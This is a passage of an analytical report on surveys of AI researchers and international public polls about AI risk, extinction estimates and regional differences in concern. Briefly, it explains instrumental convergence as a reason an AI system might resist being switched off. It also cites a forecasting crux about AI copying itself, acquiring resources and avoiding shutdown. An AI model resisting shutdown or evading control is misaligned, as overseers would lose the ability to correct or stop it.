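Researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. Researchers gave a much later date when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. In the 2024 survey that date was 2098, 56 years after HLMI. This gap is odd, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording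 may explain some of it. Neither date is very reliable, but both have moved closer, with the forecast for occupations falling from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023.

The rise in the median chance of extinction, from 5% to 10% on the general question, overstates the change in opinion. The mean answer to that question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question combined.

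Experts' answers also vary widely around these averages. A quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything, and that laypeople therefore can't defer to it as they would to an expert consensus.

People often shorten the result in a way that changes its meaning. In an interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all." But a researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance that everyone dies and an 8% chance that people live permanently under the control of machines would also answer 10%. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents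 wrote about other kinds of disaster, which it takes as some evidence that the share is low.

Researchers who accept a substantial risk also disagree about whether AI should slow down. When asked in the 2024 survey what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about AI safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

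All these answers predate the Hugging Face attack by at least a year and a half. In a survey from October 2026, after the attack, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and almost four in ten wanted the most advanced AI slowed down, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported. With so few respondents, the margin of error is more than nine points even if the sample was random, so the result is not evidence of a change from the 34% of 2024. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible.

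### Differences by region

The AI Impacts surveys don't show that American researchers are more worried about AI than their colleagues elsewhere, which suggests that fear of AI is not peculiar to Americans.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 wave, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years (2046), while those from North America expected it in 74 (2090). The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). The regional gap was larger than any change in the overall forecast since then.

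In the 2023 wave, researchers who had studied in Asia again expected HLMI earlier than the rest and gave a higher median estimate for extinction or disempowerment, according to the AI Impacts FAQ. The FAQ doesn't give the size of either gap, so it isn't clear whether the 44-year difference of 2016 has lasted. Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave has no figures by region.

People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. AI Impacts infers that, without this bias, respondents would have judged AI to be nearer and more dangerous. The adjustment would probably be small, but it runs against the usual suspicion that the people who reply are unusually alarmed. Researchers who had studied in the United States and Europe were worried too. In 2023, every group AI Impacts checked gave a median of at least 5%.

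These comparisons group researchers by where they earned their first degree, which is a poor measure of nationality and an even poorer one of where they work now. A researcher who studied in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian, while one who grew up in Beijing but studied at Stanford counts as North American. "Asia" also combines China with countries such as India, Japan and South Korea. So the surveys don't show what researchers working in China believe, and the results could be consistent with the indifference that Lin found in the Chinese industry. But they make it hard to argue that only people with an American education take the danger seriously.

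Nordic experts are also divided. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Other respondents considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

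### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. This seems to contradict the AI Impacts result, which came from a different question.

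The respondents worked in 92 countries. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China, and 29% lived in the European Union. The survey probably missed many Chinese researchers, because it was available only in English and the team found its sample through papers in English. The team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue.

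No single worry dominated. These were some of the results:

| Chief worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, so each category's share is small. Someone who wrote about AI that people can't control might be counted under "alignment and control" rather than "existential risk". Those two categories and "disempowerment" add up to at most 8.4%, since an answer could belong to more than one. That total is still smaller than the share for malicious use alone, but 3% is too low an estimate of everyone whose chief worry resembles loss of control.

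Most researchers could see a real chance of extinction even though very few name it as their chief worry. If the same 1,000 researchers answered both surveys, the AI Impacts median implies that at least 500 would put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, and the London survey implies that 34 would name existential risk as their chief worry. Even if all 34 were among those 500, at least 466 researchers would give such an outcome a 5% chance or more and name something else as their chief worry.

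The 2024 AI Impacts survey found this pattern when it asked respondents how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Of those respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% had the same level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, according to Portfolio. The general extinction question had no time limit, so some researchers may put most of the risk more than thirty years away.

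This doesn't remove the tension completely, because even a 5% chance of extinction means far more expected deaths than fake videos do. A researcher who ranked worries by expected deaths would name extinction first. Most evidently don't, either because they care more about harm that is close and nearly certain or because they don't fully believe their own estimate. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

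Researchers' fears also vary with what they expect AI to become. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who don't. But those who consider it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The London respondents were positive about AI overall, and only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers, much like proponents of the normal-technology view, worry about how people use AI rather than about a superintelligence. That seems to fit the most common answers. But in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the London team discusses, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In another survey that the team cites, 76% of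 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. This doesn't show whether they thought AI could cause extinction, since other methods might produce general intelligence.

### Familiarity with safety research

Many researchers give an opinion on extinction risk from AI without knowing the main arguments for it. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims because these are useful for almost any goal. A system designed to cure cancer and one designed to win at chess could both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off. So a system might resist being switched off even if nobody gave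 it a survival instinct. This is the standard answer to Andreessen's argument that AI has no reason to fight for its existence.

Yet 78% of the same experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can be uneasy about AI or reject the danger without having read the literature, so Field's finding weakens the authority of both opinions.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they report that 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Together with the 72% in the latest wave, this suggests that support for safety research grew before ChatGPT and has stayed high. But Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so the 68% would include researchers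 who want self-driving cars to recognise cyclists reliably.

AI researchers surveyed in 2019 had high trust in scientific and international organisations to develop AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Facebook and Chinese technology companies. So some of the suspicion between the US and Chinese AI industries was already present among researchers well before governments began arguing about who should slow down.

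### Disputes over the questions and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that many of AI Impacts' questions adopt the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argued that the framing of the extinction question promotes the idea. It placed the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

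Several parts of AI Impacts' reply are convincing. Half the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Four differently worded questions about extreme outcomes had median answers of 5% or 10%. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest. Even if the 5% who quit and the 5% who skipped an extinction question were all the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%.

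AI Impacts found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a view on the subject.

But none of these checks addresses the broader complaint that people may choose a number like 5% because a survey asks them for a percentage. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, and that it knows of no other result like the one Karger and colleagues found. It also says that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat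 higher numbers, although one would expect them to have corrected an obvious mistake. This is a good reason to think that many researchers see a serious risk, but a weaker reason to trust the difference between 5% and 10%.

Dietterich's objection could also affect who takes part, if researchers who dislike the questions refuse to answer them. AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 survey for their reasons, and two of the twelve who replied said their motives included preventing consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common this motive is.

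Because the response rate was low, the survey alone can't rule out a large bias, and readers have to reason about the 90% who didn't answer. In 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 people, put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. They made up 4% of those invited. It is very unlikely that everyone who didn't answer puts the risk below 10%, especially since AI Impacts pays respondents, usually $50, to encourage people without strong opinions to reply too.

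The London survey has the same problem to a greater degree. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited. The 4,260 whose answers they analysed are 4.3% of those invited, which explains why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%. By that stricter measure, AI Impacts' own rate for 2024 falls from 10% to 8%. The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to respond. Neither survey is clearly more representative, though AI Impacts did more to reduce and measure the bias.

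Self-selected audiences can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The event took place more than two years later and the wording differed slightly, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

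Interviews with AI company staff have a similar weakness. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

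The large surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic conferences. Those researchers may think differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for themselves.

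A sample with more company staff would not necessarily be more afraid. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Employees may expect faster progress but have more confidence in the people managing it. The survey's industry category also includes every sort of firm, so those respondents may have little in common with staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

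### Forecasters who tried to persuade one another

Survey respondents don't discuss their estimates with each other. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would agree after hearing each other's reasons. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

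AI specialists and superforecasters largely failed to agree on the risk from AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the specialists gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.1%. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

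Selection may account for some of the difference. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' knowledge may have made them more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to become experts.

The institute next gave a smaller group more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two sides discussed their reasons and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their beliefs about 2100. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

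One of their best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two sides.

The two sides were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Many sceptics evidently accept that AI could go badly wrong and mainly doubt that it will do so this century. Such a sceptic could support slow, careful preparation but would see little reason for an emergency halt.

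Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts have since been tested. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, which suggests that both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But the institute found no reliable connection between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk.

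By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did on at least some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Assuming general intelligence arrives this century, the panel's dates for it were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both are later than the 2042 that AI Impacts reports for HLMI, but the definitions and respondents differ.

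The panel's experts disagree with each other almost as widely as the AI Impacts respondents do. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this spread and warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Such optimism could lead them to expect powerful AI too soon, whatever they believe about its dangers.

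The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress best matched reality, and the average answer was 23%. One report made this look like a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The two are different, because a member who was certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose the rapid scenario could still consider it impossible. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

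In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which appeared in Greek on Insider.gr, relied on this work to conclude that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the chance remains worryingly high.

Panels of this kind are often less international than the conference-based surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give their opinions, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Of its 272 participants, 43.1% came from North America, 36.0% from Europe and 8.1% from Asia. About 22 people from Asia are too few to show whether experts there see the risks differently. The organisers started with their own database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to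 nominate colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. Recruiting this way tends to bring in people who already know each other.

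## Polls of the public across countries

Polls of the public cover many countries that expert panels barely reach. They show that Americans are among the publics most worried about AI in general, but Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks are about as worried. None of the polls below covers both American and Chinese views on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which is the comparison that would matter most to this debate.

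### Pew's survey of 25 countries

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, asked people how the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. The choices were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers from 28,333 adults in 24 countries, surveyed between January and April 2025, and from 5,023 Americans, surveyed that June. Interviewers phoned people in 13 countries and met them face to face in ten, including India and Brazil. Americans and Australians answered mainly online, through panels built from random samples.

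Pew also asked how much people trusted their own country, the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives both sets of answers, in percentages, for twelve of the countries. The American answers on trust come from a separate survey of 3,605 people in March 2025.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Trust own country | Trust US | Trust EU | Trust China |
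|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 | 44 | 43 | 13 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 37 | 32 | 42 | 33 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 65 | 30 | 59 | 15 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 36 | 35 | 26 | 32 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 22 | 37 | 38 | 34 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 64 | 33 | 57 | 17 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 57 | 37 | 56 | 24 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 | 33 | 71 | 23 |
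| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 41 | 41 | 43 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 46 | 79 | 72 | 79 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 89 | 64 | 44 | 27 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 55 | 58 | 53 | 21 |
| Median of all 25 | 34 | 42 | 16 | 55 | 37 | 53 | 27 |

Outside the United States, Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points. Chance alone could explain the order of the five most worried countries. Americans and Australians may also have been more frank than the rest, because most of them answered on a screen rather than to an interviewer. That can't fully explain their high figures, because Italians, who answered by phone, and Brazilians, who answered in person, were about as worried.

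South Korea looks less unusual if the middle answer is counted as well. There, 77% were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 88% in the United States, so the gap between the two countries shrinks from 34 points to 11. On this measure, Canadians are slightly more worried than Americans, at 90%. In India, 26% gave no answer, and leaving them out raises the mainly concerned share from 19% to 26%.

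The United States stands out most for how worried its young adults are. Among Americans, 47% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 54% of those aged 50 or over. In Greece, the figures were 18% and 59%. Poushter and colleagues list significant age gaps for 19 countries, including the United States. Young adults in the other 18 were less worried than young Americans, though Australians came close at 42%. The remaining six countries had no clear age gap and much less concern overall. Among people aged 50 or over, Brazilians, Greeks, Italians and Australians were more worried than Americans.

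Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. In most countries, few people trusted either of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. More people trusted China than the United States in Indonesia, South Africa, Turkey and Mexico, while Americans and Japanese were among the most distrustful of China. People's general opinion of a country strongly affected their answers. For example, 55% of Turks who viewed China favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those who viewed it unfavourably. The answers probably reflect a country's reputation more than what people know about its AI rules.

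### Ipsos and Public First

Ipsos, a polling company based in Paris, asks people separately whether AI products make them excited and whether they make them nervous, so one person can report both. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), its survey of 32 countries, finds that many people do and that the two feelings are almost equally common. People in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous, while people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

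An average of 50% across the 32 countries said AI products made them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% said so in Britain, and only 29% were excited. Britain looks fairly moderate in Pew's poll, with 39% mainly concerned, because Pew's question has a separate category for people with mixed feelings, while the Ipsos question counts all of them as nervous.

Ipsos also found that attitudes had shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and had changed little since. But a stable world average can hide changes in individual countries, and Americans' opinion of AI seems to have worsened recently.

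Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a study published in June 2026. It has asked Americans the same question every year since 2024. Dahlkamp (2026) reports in *People around the world see a winner on AI* that 39% of Americans in 2024 thought AI would make society better and 34% thought it would make society worse. The 2025 figures were 40% and 36%. In 2026, only 31% expected AI to make society better and 40% expected it to make society worse, so the optimists' four-point lead in 2025 had become a nine-point deficit. A change of that size is unlikely to be due to chance if Public First interviewed around 1,200 Americans each time, the average for its 15 countries.

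Americans aged 18 to 24 moved even further, from a four-point lead for the optimists in 2025 to a 13-point lead for the pessimists. This evidence is weaker because a sample of 1,200 American adults would contain only about 150 people of that age, and a swing of up to 20 points between two groups that small could be due to chance. But young people in Britain moved in a similar way, and Pew's much larger American sample had already shown unusual worry among the young.

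Public First's international ranking resembles Pew's at the top but not further down. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on what AI would do to society, followed by France, Britain and Germany, according to GZERO Media (2026). Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Yet Brazilians were among the most worried in Pew's survey, where only 10% were mainly excited. The difference seems too large to be explained by people who feel uneasy about AI in daily life but still expect it to improve society.

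Just over a third of Public First's respondents named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Losing control of advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse.

The poll also asked which country dominates AI. Just over half of Americans named the United States, as did majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam. People in the other 11 countries saw China as the leader, and in Germany only 23% thought the United States was dominant. The publics in France, Britain and Germany therefore tend to be gloomy about AI and to see China as ahead.

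### What people thought in 2019

Americans were worried about AI before the public argument over whether it could cause human extinction. In 2019 Gallup surveyed 154,195 people in 142 countries for the World Risk Poll, which it conducts for a British charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Gallup asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions" would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

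About three years before ChatGPT was released, 47% of North Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful, The Next Web reported. The share was 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 43% in Europe, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. In China, 9% expected AI to be mostly harmful, 59% expected it to be mostly helpful, and the rest chose neither answer.

These results make it hard to attribute the difference between East and West to recent warnings from AI companies, because the gap between North America and East Asia was already 36 points in 2019. But the question mentioned robots, and respondents may have been thinking of factories or films, so the figures can't show how opinion has changed since.

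The Pew and Public First polls don't cover China, so evidence about its public comes from fewer sources than frequent headlines suggest. The figure that more than 85% of Chinese people see AI as mainly beneficial comes from the Stanford index, which doesn't run its own poll for this comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew, KPMG and others. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of existing polls, also concludes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons. Agreement between such compilations adds little evidence when they rest on some of the same surveys.

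### Fear of catastrophe and support for regulation

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for safer AI, came closer than Pew to asking about catastrophe. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its report on the survey, presented the results as a sign that concern about AI was about to enter the mainstream.

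*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors work at the foundation, gives a more cautious account. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. That ranking appears to conflict with Public First's finding a year later that a third of people counted AI among their top concerns. Concern may have grown, but Public First also asked about the next five years, which favours problems that people expect to get worse.

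There is good reason not to rely on a circulating claim that Seismic found worry about losing control of AI falling from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic did its five-country fieldwork in a single month, so the earlier number presumably comes from another poll, and nobody has shown that the two polls asked the same question. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's 2025 survey and a 2023 British government survey as examples.

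The same paper reports that the public considers catastrophic risks unlikely, so that 60% is not a forecast of disaster either. When the team tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, warnings about existential risk did the least in every demographic group to make people want to act, while warnings about jobs and children did the most. This was a test of campaign material, so it doesn't show that people think extinction is impossible.

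The table separates three kinds of opinion that headlines often run together.

| Kind of opinion | Closest comparison available | United States | Elsewhere | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern, 2025 | Poushter and colleagues: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | Italy 50%, Britain 39%, Japan 28%, India 19%, South Korea 16% | China, Vietnam, Singapore and all others outside the 25 countries |
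| General concern, 2019 | The Next Web, on the World Risk Poll: AI will mostly harm people in my country | 47% (North America) | Europe 43%, Southeast Asia 25%, China 9% | Few countries, but the answers are old |
| Fear of catastrophe | Trippenbach and colleagues: concerned about loss of control | No separate figure | About 60% in several polls | China, Japan, South Korea, India and all others outside Seismic's five countries |
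| Support for regulation | A related question only, from Poushter and colleagues: trust in own country to regulate AI | 44% | India 89%, Germany 70%, South Korea 55%, Greece 22% | Support itself in all 25 countries; trust in China |

The last row is a poor substitute, because a Greek who doesn't trust Greece to regulate AI might want strict European rules or no rules at all. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* covers what people want from regulators, but it relies mainly on European polls from late 2025, so it can't be used to compare Europe with East Asia.

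Pew, Seismic and Public First all conducted their interviews before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so their polls cannot show whether the attack changed opinion more in some countries than in others.

### Economic growth

The most common explanation for the pattern is that people welcome new technology when their economy is improving. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* suggests that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get better healthcare and financial services, while people in rich countries associate it with lost jobs and disinformation. Excitement about AI also seems to rise with people's optimism about their economic prospects, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which reports the company's 2025 survey of 30 countries.

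Economic growth doesn't fully explain the differences in worry between countries. Worry is low in fast-growing India and Vietnam and high in stagnant Italy and Greece, as it would be if growth were the cause. But only 28% of people in Japan are mainly concerned, even though its economy has grown slowly for three decades. In Australia, which went almost thirty years without a recession before the pandemic, 49% are mainly concerned. Americans are also far more worried than Germans, although the American economy has recently grown much faster.

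The explanation works better if people's views depend on whether they expect to gain personally. In the World Risk Poll, more than 40% of construction, manufacturing and service workers thought AI would be mostly harmful, while executives were the most optimistic group. Americans could then worry about AI even in a growing economy if they expect the gains to go to someone else. But this version is harder to test, since AI may be the reason people who dislike it are gloomy about their prospects.

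### Trust in government

People may also worry less when they trust their government to regulate AI. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of excited people did, compared with 16% of concerned people. Stanford HAI finds that people in Southeast Asia are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

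Countries with more trust tend to have less concern. The correlation in Pew's national figures is about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship. Differences in trust can account for about a quarter of the variation in concern between countries. India and Israel fit the pattern well, with high trust and low concern, as do Greece, Italy and Brazil, with low trust and high concern.

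Several East Asian and English-speaking countries do not follow the pattern in which higher trust in government goes with less concern about AI. Australians and Canadians trust their governments more than South Koreans do, yet are about three times as likely to be mainly concerned. Japanese people trust their government slightly less than Americans trust theirs, yet are much less worried.

It is also unclear whether confidence in one's own government reduces worry about AI or whether being less worried about AI makes people trust governments more. Pew found that people who were excited about AI also tended to have more trust in the United States, the European Union and China to regulate it. Confidence in one's own government would not obviously explain greater trust in foreign ones. People who like AI may simply expect anyone to handle it reasonably well.

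### Experience of AI

People who use a technology every day may find it less frightening, and evidence from within countries mostly supports this. People who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

The countries that know AI best are not the least worried, as they would be if experience also explained the differences between countries. In the United States, 47% of people had heard a lot about AI, compared with 21% in South Korea and 14% in India. Across Pew's 25 countries, concern is slightly higher where more people have heard a lot, but the correlation is about 0.4, which is weak enough to be chance. Japan is again an exception, with the highest awareness in the survey, at 53%, and fairly low concern.

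People can hear about AI without using it, and those in some countries might hear about it mainly through alarming news. A better test would be to ask people in each country how often they use AI and compare users across countries. If American users were as worried as other Americans, familiarity would not reduce concern there. The small age gap in American concern suggests this, since young Americans know more about AI than older Americans and are nearly as worried.

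### Online and urban samples

Ipsos runs its global surveys online. In countries where many people lack a good internet connection, its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole, and in most places such people like AI more than others do. If this sampling bias explained the regional pattern, East Asians should look as worried as Americans in polls that don't depend on the internet.

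Online sampling does not explain the low concern about AI in East Asia. Pew polled South Koreans and Japanese by phone, Gallup conducted the World Risk Poll by phone or in person, and both found low concern in the region. Internet use is also so widespread in South Korea and Japan that an online sample would miss relatively few people.

Polls disagree about Latin America. Ipsos, which polls online, found people there more positive than Europeans and North Americans, while the World Risk Poll found more pessimism there than in any other region, and Pew's face-to-face interviews put Brazil among the most worried countries. The polls asked different questions, but their results are what one would expect if online polls missed poorer and rural Latin Americans. India may show a smaller gap of the same kind. Public First ranked it among the most optimistic countries, but only 16% of the Indians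 Pew interviewed at home were mainly excited, slightly fewer than were mainly concerned. Online polls therefore probably exaggerate enthusiasm in some developing countries without being the reason for East Asia's low level of worry.

### Reluctance to criticise

Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Qian similarly doubts that Chinese optimism reflects enthusiasm. If such hesitation were the main reason for low concern, worry should be lowest in authoritarian countries, and many people there should avoid giving an opinion.

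The third of Chinese respondents who chose neither "help" nor "harm" in 2019 could be hiding some unease, or they could equally have had no view about robots. Caution towards the state can't explain the results in South Korea or Japan, where people criticise their governments freely and are still less worried than Americans. Such caution might explain part of the Indian result on regulation, because 89% is an unusually high level of trust and Indians answered an interviewer in person.

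A milder form of reticence may matter more in East Asia. Survey researchers have often found that people there choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese chose "equally concerned and excited". A preference for the middle option would account for much of their gap with the United States. It doesn't fit the 2019 Chinese answers as well, since a clear majority chose "mostly help" over a neutral answer.

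Pollsters can use a *list experiment* to check whether people are afraid to speak openly. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will do my country more harm than good". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to state an opinion on the sensitive one. If the averages for the two halves were 1.5 and 1.8, about 30% of people would agree with it. If about 30% of Chinese respondents agreed in a list experiment but 9% did when asked directly, they would be far more worried than the World Risk Poll suggests.

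## Opinion inside the United States

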